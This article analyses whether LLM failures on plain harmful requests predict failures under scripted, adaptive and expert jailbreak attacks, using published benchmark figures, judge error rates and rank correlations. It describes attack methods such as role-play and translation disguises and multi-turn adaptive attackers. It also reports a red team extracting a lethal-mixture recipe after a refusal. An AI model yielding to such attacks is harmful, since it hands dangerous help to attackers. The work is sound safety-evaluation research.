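# Do safety failures on simple harmful requests predict failures under expert attack?

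## What are the two kinds of test, and what would it mean for one to predict the other?

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to decline some requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud. To find out how well this training has worked, developers and outside bodies run two broad kinds of test. In the first, testers send the model a list of harmful requests in plain words and count how many it answers. In the second, skilled people try to get a harmful answer by any means they can find, and change their approach as the model replies. An input that gets a model to help with something its safeguards exist to block is called a jailbreak. A plain test of thousands of requests can run unattended overnight, while an expert attack can take days of somebody's working time. If plain test results predicted the results of expert attacks,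 developers could save much of the expense of expert testing and catch weak models early. Whether they do depends partly on what "predict" means, and it could mean at least four things.

### One request at four levels

In the simplest kind of test, a tester sends the model a list of harmful requests, such as one for help breaking into somebody else's computer system, without disguise or pressure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 describes a list that covers 16 policy areas in seven languages. MLCommons, an industry consortium, uses 1,200 unmodified prompts as the baseline of its jailbreak benchmark. Each prompt requires only one answer from the model and one verdict on that answer, so the expense is mostly computing time. The result is reported as a percentage. Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of the harmful requests when Anthropic tested it without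 any standing instructions, and to 99.53% with the instructions used on the consumer site claude.ai.

The next level is the scripted attack, in which the tester wraps the same request in a disguise written in advance, such as a role-play, and sends it regardless of what the model has replied. Disguises are reusable, so this takes little more effort than asking plainly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of such prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity. Attacker models wrote them to break earlier GPT models, and the reported score is the share that the tested model refused. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. If the prompts were first written to attack Sol, part of that gap would come from the choice of prompts rather than from an improvement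 in Astra.

At the third level the attack is adaptive, meaning that each attempt changes in response to the model's earlier replies. Software can do this without human help. Anthropic uses a language model without safeguards, instructed to behave like a human attacker. It can make up to 400 calls to the target, can tell when the safeguards have blocked it, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try a different approach. It succeeds only if an automatic check confirms that it reached a concrete goal inside a sealed test environment, so extracting a suspicious paragraph isn't enough. OpenAI's automated attackers work over several messages in one conversation (a multi-turn attack), and OpenAI reports the results as a curve. For a budget of *n* attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. The score can only fall or stay the same as *n* grows, so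 readers can learn very little from a score unless *n* is reported.

The top level is expert red-teaming, in which skilled people, often with automated tools, look for failures before others find them. Trajectory Labs, a firm under contract to Anthropic, spent roughly 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent it more than 6,000 requests, all on hacking tasks in a test environment. The firm found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that works across many different tasks, and got no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. No percentage summarises these results. Other testers report how much effort an attack takes. The red team of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), though the team's leader, Davies (2025), in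 *State of Jailbreaks*, calls time a "pretty rough metric". The research group FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), instead estimates what a reliable jailbreak would cost an attacker in dollars.

### What the numbers count

Safeguards are everything that stops harmful answers, and OpenAI uses three kinds together. Refusal training changes the model so that it declines harmful requests. A safety classifier is a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks some of them. Account monitoring lets a company find and remove users after they have misused the model.

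Some tests cover only the model, and others also cover the safeguards around it. OpenAI ran Astra's jailbreak tests without the classifiers that protect it in production. Anthropic also obtained its 94.67% and 99.53% figures without the extra production safeguards, whereas Trajectory Labs attacked Fable 5.1 with them switched on. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the safeguards make enough difference for Anthropic to offer one underlying model under two names: Fable, with strong safeguards, for everyone, and Mythos for approved organisations. The plain-request score and the unsuccessful 74-hour attack therefore describe different systems. Comparing them tells us very little about whether one kind of test predicts the other, because a good classifier can make up for a model that refuses poorly.

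Measured success rates also depend on the judge, the person or model that decides whether an answer was harmful. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight kinds of attack on three open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and scored the answers in several ways. Translating requests into little-used languages succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a judge that only checked for stock refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time according to a language model that also rated how specific and convincing the answers were. The researchers then read 50 of the answers from Vicuna, one of the three models. In 31, the model had simply translated the request back into English.

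Even a fairly good judge can distort a comparison. Let α be the true share of harmful answers. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the rate a tester should expect to see as

expected rate = (true positive rate × α) + (false positive rate × (1 − α)),

where the true positive rate is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and the false positive rate is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. In their example two systems both give harmful answers half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's answers. One system still comes out at 60% and the other at 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on each. Plain-request tests have a particular problem here, since nearly all the answers are harmless. Suppose a model truly fails on 1% of requests, and the judge catches 90% of harmful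 answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The tester will see a failure rate of about 5.9%, and most of it will be false alarms.

With a judge in place, testers can compute an attack success rate, and the name covers two quantities. A rate per attempt is the share of individual tries that yield a harmful answer. A rate per request is the share of requests on which at least one try succeeded. If every try at some request has the same chance *p* of success, and the tries are independent, then the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is

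1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

Nguyen and colleagues calculate that when *p* is 1%, 90 tries raise the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once to about 60%, even though the model is no weaker than before.

The average rate per attempt isn't enough to calculate how many requests a model will answer at least once over many attempts. Suppose two models each face the same 100 requests. The first has a 1% chance of answering any of them on each try. The second always answers one particular request and never answers the other 99. Both average 1% per attempt, but after 90 tries at each request, the first model will have answered about 60 requests at least once and the second only one.

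The gap also appears in real models. When Nguyen and colleagues put 50 plain requests to Llama 2, an old open-weight model, once each, it answered none. They then repeated each request 100 times in its original wording, at an ordinary setting for randomness in the output. The stricter judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests, and the phrase-matching judge found at least one for all of them. The true figure may be lower than either, because some outputs were incoherent or off the subject, and judging 100 answers per request gives 100 chances for a false alarm. Published comparisons have set rates from many attempts against rates from one. In a comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examine, a new attack method scored 89% and an established one 31%, but the first score used the best of 392 responses per request and the second used a single response.

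### Four meanings of "predict"

In the most familiar sense, one test predicts the other if the models that do worst on plain requests also do worst under expert attack. The usual measure of this is Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 (opposite orders) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (the same order). Here are five invented models.

| Model | Plain requests answered harmfully | Rank | Requests broken by adaptive attack | Rank | Squared difference in rank |
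|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 1 | 20% | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1% | 2 | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2% | 3 | 45% | 4 | 1 |
| D | 4% | 4 | 30% | 3 | 1 |
| E | 8% | 5 | 70% | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 4. For *n* models without ties, the coefficient is 1 − 6*S*/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *S* is that sum. With five models, this gives 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

If the second column were in random order, an agreement at least this close would turn up once in 15 times. Testing seven models doesn't help much. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.64 between the size of seven models and their attack success rate, so larger models tended to resist attacks better. Chance would produce a correlation that strong about one time in eight, and the smallest model named, with 3 billion parameters, resisted attacks better than one with 7 billion.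 Showing that plain requests rank models correctly would require running both tests on many more models, with the same safeguards switched on and a judge whose errors don't vary from model to model.

A high coefficient also doesn't show how often the models fail, because it depends only on how they rank. If the adaptive-attack figures for models A to E were 95%, 94%, 97%, 96% and 99%, the coefficient would still be 0.8. A customer would learn which model was least bad but might never notice that all five fail nearly every time.

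Plain requests could also predict which topics are weakest under expert attack within a single model. Fable 5.1 did slightly worse on plain requests than Anthropic's previous release, and most of the difference came from questions about illegal substances. To learn whether an expert would also find that topic the easiest, a tester needs failure rates by topic under both tests. Each topic also needs enough plain failures to compare, which is hard to get when a model fails on only one request in 200. Topics do differ under expert attack. Davies reports that his team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful subjects, and he credits the companies' targeted investment for the difference. Some of that investment goes into classifiers that guard only one subject. A plain test of the model without its classifiers would miss their effect,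 so it might identify the model's weak topics correctly and still be wrong about the product's. It would still catch the crudest gaps, since the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that some malicious requests get a direct answer without any jailbreak.

A more ambitious claim would forecast the failure rate itself. From a small number of tries, a tester would predict what share of requests will have produced a failure after a thousand tries, then run the thousand to check. The formula for repeated attempts gives such a forecast if the tester knows *p* for each request and *p* stays constant. It may stay roughly constant under plain repetition, but probably not under adaptive attack, where the attacker uses each reply to improve the next attempt's chance of success. Nguyen and colleagues caution that their calculation need not describe such attacks. A convincing test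 would compare the forecast with a measured curve like OpenAI's, at attack budgets well beyond those used to make the forecast.

The weakest claim is that a model that fails the easy test will also fail the hard one, while a pass on the easy test implies little. The first half is nearly true by definition, because an expert can send the plain request too. But this holds only if the attacker can choose any method, since a fixed disguise can work less well than no disguise. By the stricter judge's count, Vicuna gave harmful answers to 24% of the undisguised requests and 6% of the same requests after translation. Both tests must also use the same standard of harm. When grading answers to plain requests, Anthropic's graders deliberately mark down those that discourage drug use but include procedural detail. Trajectory Labs was looking for working exploits, so a model could fail by the first standard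 and pass by the second.

To learn whether passing the simple test predicts holding up under expert attack, we need evidence from models that pass. If a group of models all refuse nearly every plain request, passing predicts a lot if they all hold up under expert attack, and little if their results vary widely. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) studies open models that all had an attack success rate of 0% on a standard set of harmful requests when they produced only their most likely answer. It estimates how much probability each model gave to other, harmful continuations, and the estimates differed by two orders of magnitude. This evidence is indirect, because the estimates are of the models' internal probabilities and no expert had attacked the models.

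The Star describes a more direct case from the British red team. An unnamed system politely apologized and refused a request about a lethal mixture, a response that any plain-request test would have scored as a pass. The team then sent it thousands of automated prompts, and it produced a list of materials and a recipe. This case shows that passing a plain-request test does not guarantee that a model will withstand expert attack. Measuring how well a pass predicts that resistance on average requires results from both tests for many models.

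## Do models that fail more simple requests also fail more often under attack?

Models that fail more simple requests probably also fail more often under attack, but not consistently. In the few comparisons that report both results for the same models, those that give more harmful answers on the easier test tend to give more under attack. The exceptions are large enough to mislead a customer choosing between two particular models. Most of this evidence comes from scripted attacks and some from adaptive ones. None of it ranks models by how well they withstand expert red-teamers.

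*HarmBench* (Mazeika et al., 2024) allows a comparison between failures on simple requests and failures under attack because it tested both on the same models. It covered 510 harmful behaviours and more than a dozen attack methods, and reported a success rate for each combination of model and method. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page, the HELM Safety leaderboard now puts 400 of these requests directly to 81 models but leaves out the attack methods. The lab marks the test as saturated, which usually means that most models score too close to perfect for it to separate them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *JailbreakBench* page covers outputs under five jailbreak methods, but for only ten subjects. Newer data are needed to compare plain requests with attacks on recent models.

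### An average can fall without the order changing

*AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) tested 39 open-weight text models for the jailbreak benchmark that MLCommons released in October 2025. The models came from the top 100 of this kind on a public ranking, excluding any that failed to run. Each model received 1,200 plain requests on 12 topics. Software then rewrote every request using each of a set of scripted tactics, such as role-play and translation, and sent the new versions to the same models. One language model judged the answers to both the plain and the rewritten requests.

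The safe rate, meaning the share of answers that the judge considered harmless, averaged 79.89% on plain requests and 60.07% under attack. Goel and colleagues call the difference the resilience gap:

resilience gap = safe rate on plain requests − safe rate under attack.

All 39 models did worse under attack than on plain requests, by about 20 percentage points on average. The benchmark also gives each model one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent, by comparing its rate of harmful answers with that of a reference model. Thirty-five models received a lower grade under attack, 29 of them by one grade and six by two.

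These figures don't show whether the attacks changed the order of the models. For example, five hypothetical models could have safe rates of 95%, 91%, 87%, 83% and 79% on plain requests. If an attack lowers every rate by 20 points, the order stays the same and the rank correlation is 1. If the rates under attack are instead 63%, 65%, 67%, 69% and 71%, every model still gets worse and the average still falls by 20 points, but the order is reversed and the correlation is −1.

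The grades don't show whether models that fail more simple requests also fail more often under attack, either. The published counts are consistent with attacks leaving the real ranking unchanged. The best two of the three models graded Very Good could have fallen to Good, and the third to Fair. The upper part of the Good group could have fallen to Fair, and its bottom five to Poor. Every model graded Fair could have fallen to Poor, and the four models that kept their grade could have already been at Poor, the lowest grade. But the counts would be the same if the five models that fell from Good to Poor had been the safest in their group. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* results page shows grades for anonymous systems and no individual scores, so outsiders can't calculate the correlation.

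Goel and colleagues treat safety on plain requests and resistance to jailbreaks as independent, writing that a system can be strong in one but not the other. They base this grading decision on their general experience and report no correlation to support it. Their results suggest, however, that a ranking of models would depend on the tactics chosen. All but one of the tactics lowered at least one text model's safe rate by more than 30 points, though their average effects differed widely. In a smaller trial with five models that accept images, one tactic always got a harmful answer from one model and never got one from another.

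A model that answered every harmful request, plain or disguised, would have a resilience gap of zero, so the gap is informative about safety only alongside the two rates it comes from. MLCommons reports all three.

The published figures allow a calculation for topics but not for models. The table shows each topic's average safe rates across the 39 models, with rank 1 for the lowest.

| Topic | Safe rate, plain | Rank | Safe rate, attacked | Rank |
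|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 59.28% | 1 | 52.87% | 1 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 73.92% | 2 | 58.67% | 5 |
| Violent crimes | 75.18% | 3 | 55.85% | 2 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 77.33% | 4 | 59.15% | 6 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 79.90% | 5 | 56.38% | 3 |
| Defamation | 81.77% | 6 | 58.50% | 4 |
| Sex-related crimes | 81.92% | 7 | 61.93% | 8 |
| Non-violent crimes | 82.26% | 8 | 59.99% | 7 |
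| Specialized advice | 84.90% | 9 | 64.58% | 11 |
| Privacy | 85.15% | 10 | 63.81% | 10 |
| Intellectual property | 88.13% | 11 | 65.87% | 12 |
| Hate | 88.90% | 12 | 63.19% | 9 |

The squared differences in rank add up to 38, which gives a rank correlation of 0.87. A developer could have learned a good deal from the plain requests about where scripted attacks would do most damage. Some of the agreement may come from the method, since both columns start from the same requests and use the same judge. If that judge is unusually strict about sexual content, for example, the topic will look weak in both. The figures are also averages, and an individual model's weak topics might shift much more between plain requests and attacks.

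### How the judge's mistakes affect the comparison

Goel and colleagues tested the MLCommons judge on a set of 921 examples with known correct verdicts, after applying all the attack techniques to the set. The judge passed 17.1% of the harmful answers as safe and flagged 29.7% of the harmless ones as harmful. It still had the best balance between the two kinds of error of the five candidates they tried. One of the others missed 84.8% of harmful answers, and another wrongly flagged 75.9% of harmless ones.

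The formula from Chouldechova and colleagues for the rate a tester should expect to see can be turned round to estimate the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate).

The judge flagged 82.9% of harmful answers, so the denominator is 0.829 − 0.297, or 0.532. It flagged 39.93% of all answers under attack, which gives a corrected rate of (0.3993 − 0.297)/0.532, or about 19%, less than half the published figure. It flagged 20.11% of answers to plain requests, and the same calculation gives about −18%.

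The share of harmful answers can't be negative, so the judge's error rates must have differed between the two conditions. A judge that wrongly flags 29.7% of harmless answers would flag at least 29.7% of all answers, even if no model gave a harmful one. This judge flagged only 20.11% of the answers to plain requests, so it must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of harmless answers there. This is expected because the examples used to measure its errors all contained attacks.

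Goel and colleagues don't report the judge's error rates on plain requests, so the true size of the gap is uncertain. Suppose the judge missed 17.1% of harmful answers both on plain requests and under attack. The true failure rate on plain requests would then be between zero, if every answer it flagged was a false alarm, and about 24%, if none was. The attacks would have raised the failure rate by about 19 points in the first case and lowered it by about five in the second. The second case is unlikely, because a judge that wrongly flags nearly a third of harmless answers under attack probably wrongly flags some on plain requests too. The published gap of 20 points may still reflect both a real loss of safety and a judge that wrongly flags more answers when requests are disguised.

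A poor judge can still rank models correctly if its error rates are the same for every model and it flags harmful answers more often than harmless ones. In this benchmark, the error rates must have varied between models. Three models were graded Very Good on plain requests. Under attack, no model did better than Good and only one of those three fell as far as Fair, so the other two were graded Good. On the MLCommons results page, Good covers observed rates of harmful answers from 7.7% to 23.1%. If the judge had wrongly flagged 29.7% of those two models' harmless answers, as it did for the examples, their observed rates would have been above 23.1%. Its false alarm rate was therefore lower for them. Such differences can change a model's rank without any difference in how the models behave.

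### When the order does change

In *ForesightSafety Bench*, Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models with plain requests and again with five jailbreak methods, and found "a substantial reshuffling of safety rankings". Meta's Llama models seemed robust to plain requests, but under attack their rate of harmful answers rose severalfold in some cases and by orders of magnitude in others. Anthropic's Claude models held up well, and in some cases gave fewer harmful answers under attack than they did to plain requests.

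This is evidence against a tight link, but the researchers describe the reshuffling without giving a rank correlation. A coefficient of either 0.3 or 0.8 could look like substantial reshuffling on a chart of 22 models. Large multiples can also mislead when the starting failure rate is near zero. A model whose rate rises from 0.1% to 1% fails ten times as often, but may still be safer than one that stays at 5%.

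The most useful data on adaptive attacks come from Cisco. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and an average of about 466 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could adapt after each reply. They conclude that single-turn results do not reliably predict multi-turn resistance. Cisco sells AI security and mentions its product AI Defense in its summary of the study, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models can't protect themselves, which is a reason to check the conclusion against the numbers.

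The public leaderboard run by Cisco sorts its single-turn prompts into 55 types. Only one is a direct question, and nearly all the others disguise the request, so these prompts are not plain requests in the sense used by MLCommons. Some of the disguises are mild, such as light rewording, which was among the most successful types, with a success rate of 29.21%. The study therefore mostly compares scripted attacks with adaptive ones and provides less evidence about plain requests.

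Conley and Chang's written findings include enough data to calculate both rates for nine of the models. Rank 1 is the model with the lowest attack success rate.

| Model | Single-turn success | Rank | Multi-turn success | Rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 1 | 11.16% | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 2 | 24.68% | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 3 | 23.50% | 3 | 0 |
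| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 4 | 73.35% | 8 | 16 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98% | 5 | 43.47% | 7 | 4 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 6 | 7.89% | 1 | 25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 7 | 88.30% | 9 | 4 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 8 | 28.87% | 5 | 9 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 9 | 30.85% | 6 | 9 |

The squared differences in rank add up to 72, so the rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 72)/(9 × 80), or 0.40. With only nine models, two unrelated rankings would agree at least this closely about one time in seven, so this result doesn't rule out chance.

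The missing six models are all fairly resistant to multi-turn attacks, and the four Claude models among them also resist single prompts very well. Adding the six should therefore raise the correlation, which can be checked against other published figures. *Cisco Built an LLM Security Leaderboard* (Shvartsman) quotes combined security scores for three of them. The combined score weights single-turn and multi-turn resistance equally, according to Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley, who introduced the leaderboard. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a combined score of 92.2 and resisted 87.03% of multi-turn attacks, so it must have resisted 2 × 92.2 − 87.03, or about 97.4%, of single prompts. Its single-prompt attack success rate is therefore about 2.6%. The same method gives about 9.6% each for GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports 3.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. The rates for Claude Haiku 4.5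 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are between 2.19% and 3.64%, the range Cisco gives for all its Claude results.

With all 15 models, the rank correlation is between 0.45 and 0.51, depending on the exact rates for those last two. A correlation this strong would occur by chance between about one time in 20 and one time in 40. These odds somewhat overstate the evidence because models from the same company often share training methods, so they aren't fully independent. For example, the 15 entries include GPT-5.4 and its Mini and Nano versions, as well as two entries for the same Grok model with different settings.

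Leaving out one model, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, raises the correlation to between 0.63 and 0.71. Nova 2 Lite failed on about a third of the single prompts but on fewer multi-turn attacks than any other model. It is an exception to the pattern, but this doesn't show that it would withstand an expert. An expert isn't limited to the multi-turn strategies that Cisco tried, and could use the single-turn disguises that already work on it about a third of the time.

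Single-turn results separate groups of models better than they rank models within a group. All nine models with single-turn attack success rates below 10% had multi-turn rates below 25%. Of the six models with higher single-turn rates, all but Nova 2 Lite had multi-turn rates above 28%. Among the nine, however, single-turn rates predicted multi-turn rates poorly. GPT-5.4 failed on only 2.74% of single prompts but had the highest multi-turn rate of the nine. GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano failed on more than three times as many single prompts as GPT-5.4, but on only about half as many multi-turn attacks.

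Some of the disorder within that group is probably noise. The study contains nearly five attacks for every conversation, so the 466 attacks on each model aren't independent. Treating them as independent would give the 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5 a margin of error of about 2.9 points either way. Counting each conversation as a single observation, the most cautious choice, widens the margin to about 6.3 points. Eight of the 15 models have multi-turn rates between 7% and 17%, so much of their order could change if Cisco ran the test again.

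The levels in the two columns are harder to compare than the ranks. MLCommons sent the same requests with and without disguise, but Cisco didn't pair its two tests request by request. Cisco's researchers also chose the prompts partly because they were likely to work. A difference between the single-turn and multi-turn rates may therefore reflect the choice of prompts as well as the number of turns. In an earlier Cisco study of eight open-weight models, multi-turn success rates were two to ten times as high as single-turn rates, but the models could still have ranked in exactly the same order on both tests.

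Within a single model, Grok 4.1 Fast, turning on reasoning mode lowered the success rate of single-turn attacks from 34.15% to 23.98% and of multi-turn attacks from 88.30% to 43.47%. Both rates would be expected to fall if resistance to the two kinds of attack partly depended on the same abilities. But the single-turn rate fell by less than a third and the multi-turn rate by about half, so a developer who ran only the single-turn test would have underestimated the improvement against multi-turn attacks.

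### Tests agree more when they have more in common

Correlations calculated from only a few models can be badly misleading. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared two safety tests for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Across seven models, the rank correlation was −0.64, meaning that models that did well on one test tended to do badly on the other. Across 18 models, it was 0.02, or almost no relationship. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, whether positive or negative. A correlation of 0.40 from nine models may be unreliable for the same reason.

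Wang and colleagues also come closest to a direct answer for scripted attacks. One of their tests, AgentHarm, measures whether a model will carry out harmful tasks that take several steps. Another uses 50 forbidden requests, each in three scripted disguises. Across 19 models, the rank correlation between safety on the two tests was 0.72 after adjusting for general knowledge. The researchers made this adjustment because differences in general capability could push both safety scores in the same direction. They ranked the models on both tests and on a pair of knowledge exams, removed the part of each safety ranking that the knowledge ranking could predict, and correlated what was left.

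The result supports a link, but its size is very uncertain. When Wang and colleagues repeated the calculation on resampled sets of developers, the 95% interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97. AgentHarm is also an imperfect substitute for a list of plain requests. It scores how much of a harmful task the model completes, so a model that lacks the skill to finish the task can look safe. The safest AgentHarm score in their main comparison belongs to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that did poorly on the harder of the two knowledge exams. Adjusting for exam results only partly corrects for this, because the exams don't measure skill with tools.

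Other studies suggest why the coefficients vary so much. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compares models' results on HarmBench and JailbreakBench, which contain different harmful requests, under the same three automated attacks. The rank correlation between the two benchmarks was 0.96 or higher for every attack. The same models came first and last on both, and the few differences in order were between neighbours in the middle with almost identical scores. So switching from one broad set of harmful requests to another hardly changes the ranking if the attack stays the same.

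Model rankings can show no agreement when the tests measure different risks. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compares the rankings of 12 models on four tests using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning identical rankings. The result was 0.10, below the 0.25 that four random rankings would give on average. Llama 4 Maverick did worst on a test in which attackers hide instructions in the material that an agent reads. The attacks succeeded 21 times as often against it as against the next-worst model. But it had one of the best results on a test of whether agents misbehave to reach a goal.

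The comparison between plain requests and expert attacks falls somewhere between these cases. Both test whether a model will help with something harmful, so some agreement is likely. But experts use completely different methods, which they adapt to each model. A plain-request score therefore probably predicts expert results less well than the 0.72 for scripted disguises suggests, unless noise in the scores is hiding a stronger link.

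## Could a real link be hidden now that leading models refuse nearly every simple request?

Yes, because when leading models refuse nearly every simple request, their scores differ so little that chance can hide a real link between those scores and results under attack. Two tests may also correlate only because both depend on something else, such as the models' general ability or the judge's scoring habits. Standard formulas can roughly estimate how far each problem could shift a published correlation from the true one.

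### Too few failures to rank the models

When nearly all models score close to zero failures, a test loses information about how they differ. This floor effect now limits plain-request tests of leading models. Stewart and Botter (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined four HELM Safety datasets that might plausibly measure refusal of harmful requests and found three of them saturated. Tong and colleagues recorded almost no harmful answers to plain requests from the leading models, although DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale failed on 11.67%. On *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 tied with perfect scores of 1.00, but only because filters blocked the prompts before they reached either model, so the tie doesn't measure how well the two models would refuse on their own. The other models scored between 0.17 and 0.89, so the test still distinguishes between models that fail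 more often.

A model that shows no failures in a test may still have a true failure rate above zero. Suppose it gets 1,200 simple harmful requests and gives no harmful answers. If its true failure rate were 0.25%, the chance of this result would be (1 − 0.0025)^1,200, or about 5%, so a tester can't confidently rule that rate out. At that rate, a million such requests would produce about 2,500 harmful answers.

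Comparing two models takes far more requests. The number needed for each model is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true failure rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference where there is none to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance, or 80% power, of detecting a real one. Telling 0.5% from 1% takes about 4,700 requests per model. Telling 10% from 20%, which is also a doubling, takes about 200. With only 1,200 requests each, a tester would have about a 30% chance of detecting the difference between 0.5% and 1%. About one time in ten, the worse model would tie with the better one or beat it.

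Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) note in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that jailbreak datasets typically contain 100 to 500 prompts and that researchers often use only part of them. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), four models refused between 91% and 99% of harmful requests sent in encoded form. With 100 prompts per condition, differences below about 15 percentage points could have been noise. The paper suggests addressing this by including a model that refuses much less often or by grading refusals on a scale instead of as yes or no.

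Harder requests would also help. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied a method from educational testing to eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. In their statistical model, the information that one request provides about a model is

*a*² × *P*(1 − *P*),

where *P* is the chance that the model responds safely and *a* measures how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones. For equal *a*, a request that a model refuses half the time is about 50 times as informative as one that it refuses 99.5% of the time. About ten requests, chosen to suit each model, were enough to reproduce the full HarmBench ranking with a correlation above 0.9. But those models ranged from very small to very large, and requests that separate such a varied group may not separate the leading few.

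### How noise weakens a correlation

A test's reliability is the share of variation in its scores that comes from real differences between models. Suppose a group of models has an average true failure rate of 0.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.13 percentage points. A test of 1,200 requests adds random error with a standard deviation of about 0.20 points. The reliability is then 0.13²/(0.13² + 0.20²), or about 0.3, so most of the variation in scores is random error.

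Unreliable scores pull a correlation towards zero, an effect that statisticians call attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2).

If the true correlation between failure rates on plain requests and under expert attack is 0.8, and the two tests have reliabilities of 0.3 and 0.8, the observed correlation will be 0.8 × √0.24, or about 0.39, so a strong link would look weak. The formula assumes that the errors in the two tests are unrelated, and it is exact for ordinary correlations but approximate for rank correlations.

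A researcher can estimate the underlying correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root, but this also magnifies the sampling error. With 15 models, an observed correlation of 0.39 has a 95% interval from about −0.15 to 0.75. Dividing by √0.24 widens the interval to between −0.31 and 1.53, which extends past the maximum possible correlation of 1. With so few models, the correction shows that a strong link is possible but gives little evidence for one.

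Wang and colleagues found a stronger correlation after they changed a test on which many models had perfect scores. They first measured resistance to jailbreaks with a single role-play disguise, and half of the 22 models refused every request. The correlation between this resistance and safety on AgentHarm, the test of harmful multi-step tasks, was 0.50 after adjusting for general knowledge. When they averaged over three disguises, no model had a perfect score and the correlation rose to 0.72. The additional disguises also tripled the number of answers and covered more kinds of attack, so removing the perfect scores may not explain the whole increase.

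They also sent the models a set of openly harmful requests, and each model refused 83% to 100% of them. Refusal on this set correlated at only 0.24 with AgentHarm safety, again after adjusting for knowledge. A floor effect would produce a weak correlation like this, but with 17 models it could also be due to chance or a real difference between the two tests.

Noise is a poor explanation for a weak correlation when the scores are widely spread. Wang and colleagues estimated reliability by repeatedly splitting each test's items into two random halves and comparing the models' scores. After adjusting for the shorter length of a half, reliability was 0.96 for AgentHarm and 0.97 for the jailbreak test. At those levels, a true correlation of 0.8 would still appear as 0.77. However, this method doesn't measure variation between runs, and each model took each test only once. In Cisco's comparison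 of single-turn and multi-turn attacks, even the lowest single-turn rate reflects more than 40 successes, so a floor effect in the single-turn scores probably explains little of the disagreement.

Even perfectly accurate tests will correlate less strongly within a group of similar models. If *r* is the correlation across all models, and *u* is the spread of plain-request scores among leading models as a fraction of the spread among all models, the correlation among the leading ones is roughly

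*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

With *r* at 0.8 and *u* at 0.3, this is 0.37. Testing more requests would not raise it, because it already excludes noise. For a customer choosing between two leading models, 0.37 is the relevant figure, even if the correlation is 0.8 across models in general.

Averaging tests that measure different things can also hide a link. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compared a combined score from existing safety tests with results on newly generated red-teaming prompts. The rank correlation was −0.04, and a model's rank differed by about seven places on average. Each test of whether models refuse harmful prompts correlated positively with the new results on its own, but the combined score also included content-moderation tests, which correlated negatively. The Qwen 3.5 models, for example, were safe on 98% to 99% of the new prompts but scored about 42% on one moderation test.

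### Causes that two tests share

Safety scores on plain requests and under attack could correlate strongly because more capable models do better on both. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues measured how closely safety benchmarks followed general capability. They gave each chat model a capability score based on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, then calculated the rank correlation between capability and each safety score. A higher safety score always meant a safer model.

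| What the safety benchmark measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising ethical norms (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Resisting disguises written by people | −0.31 |
| Resisting prompts written by an attacker model | −0.43 |
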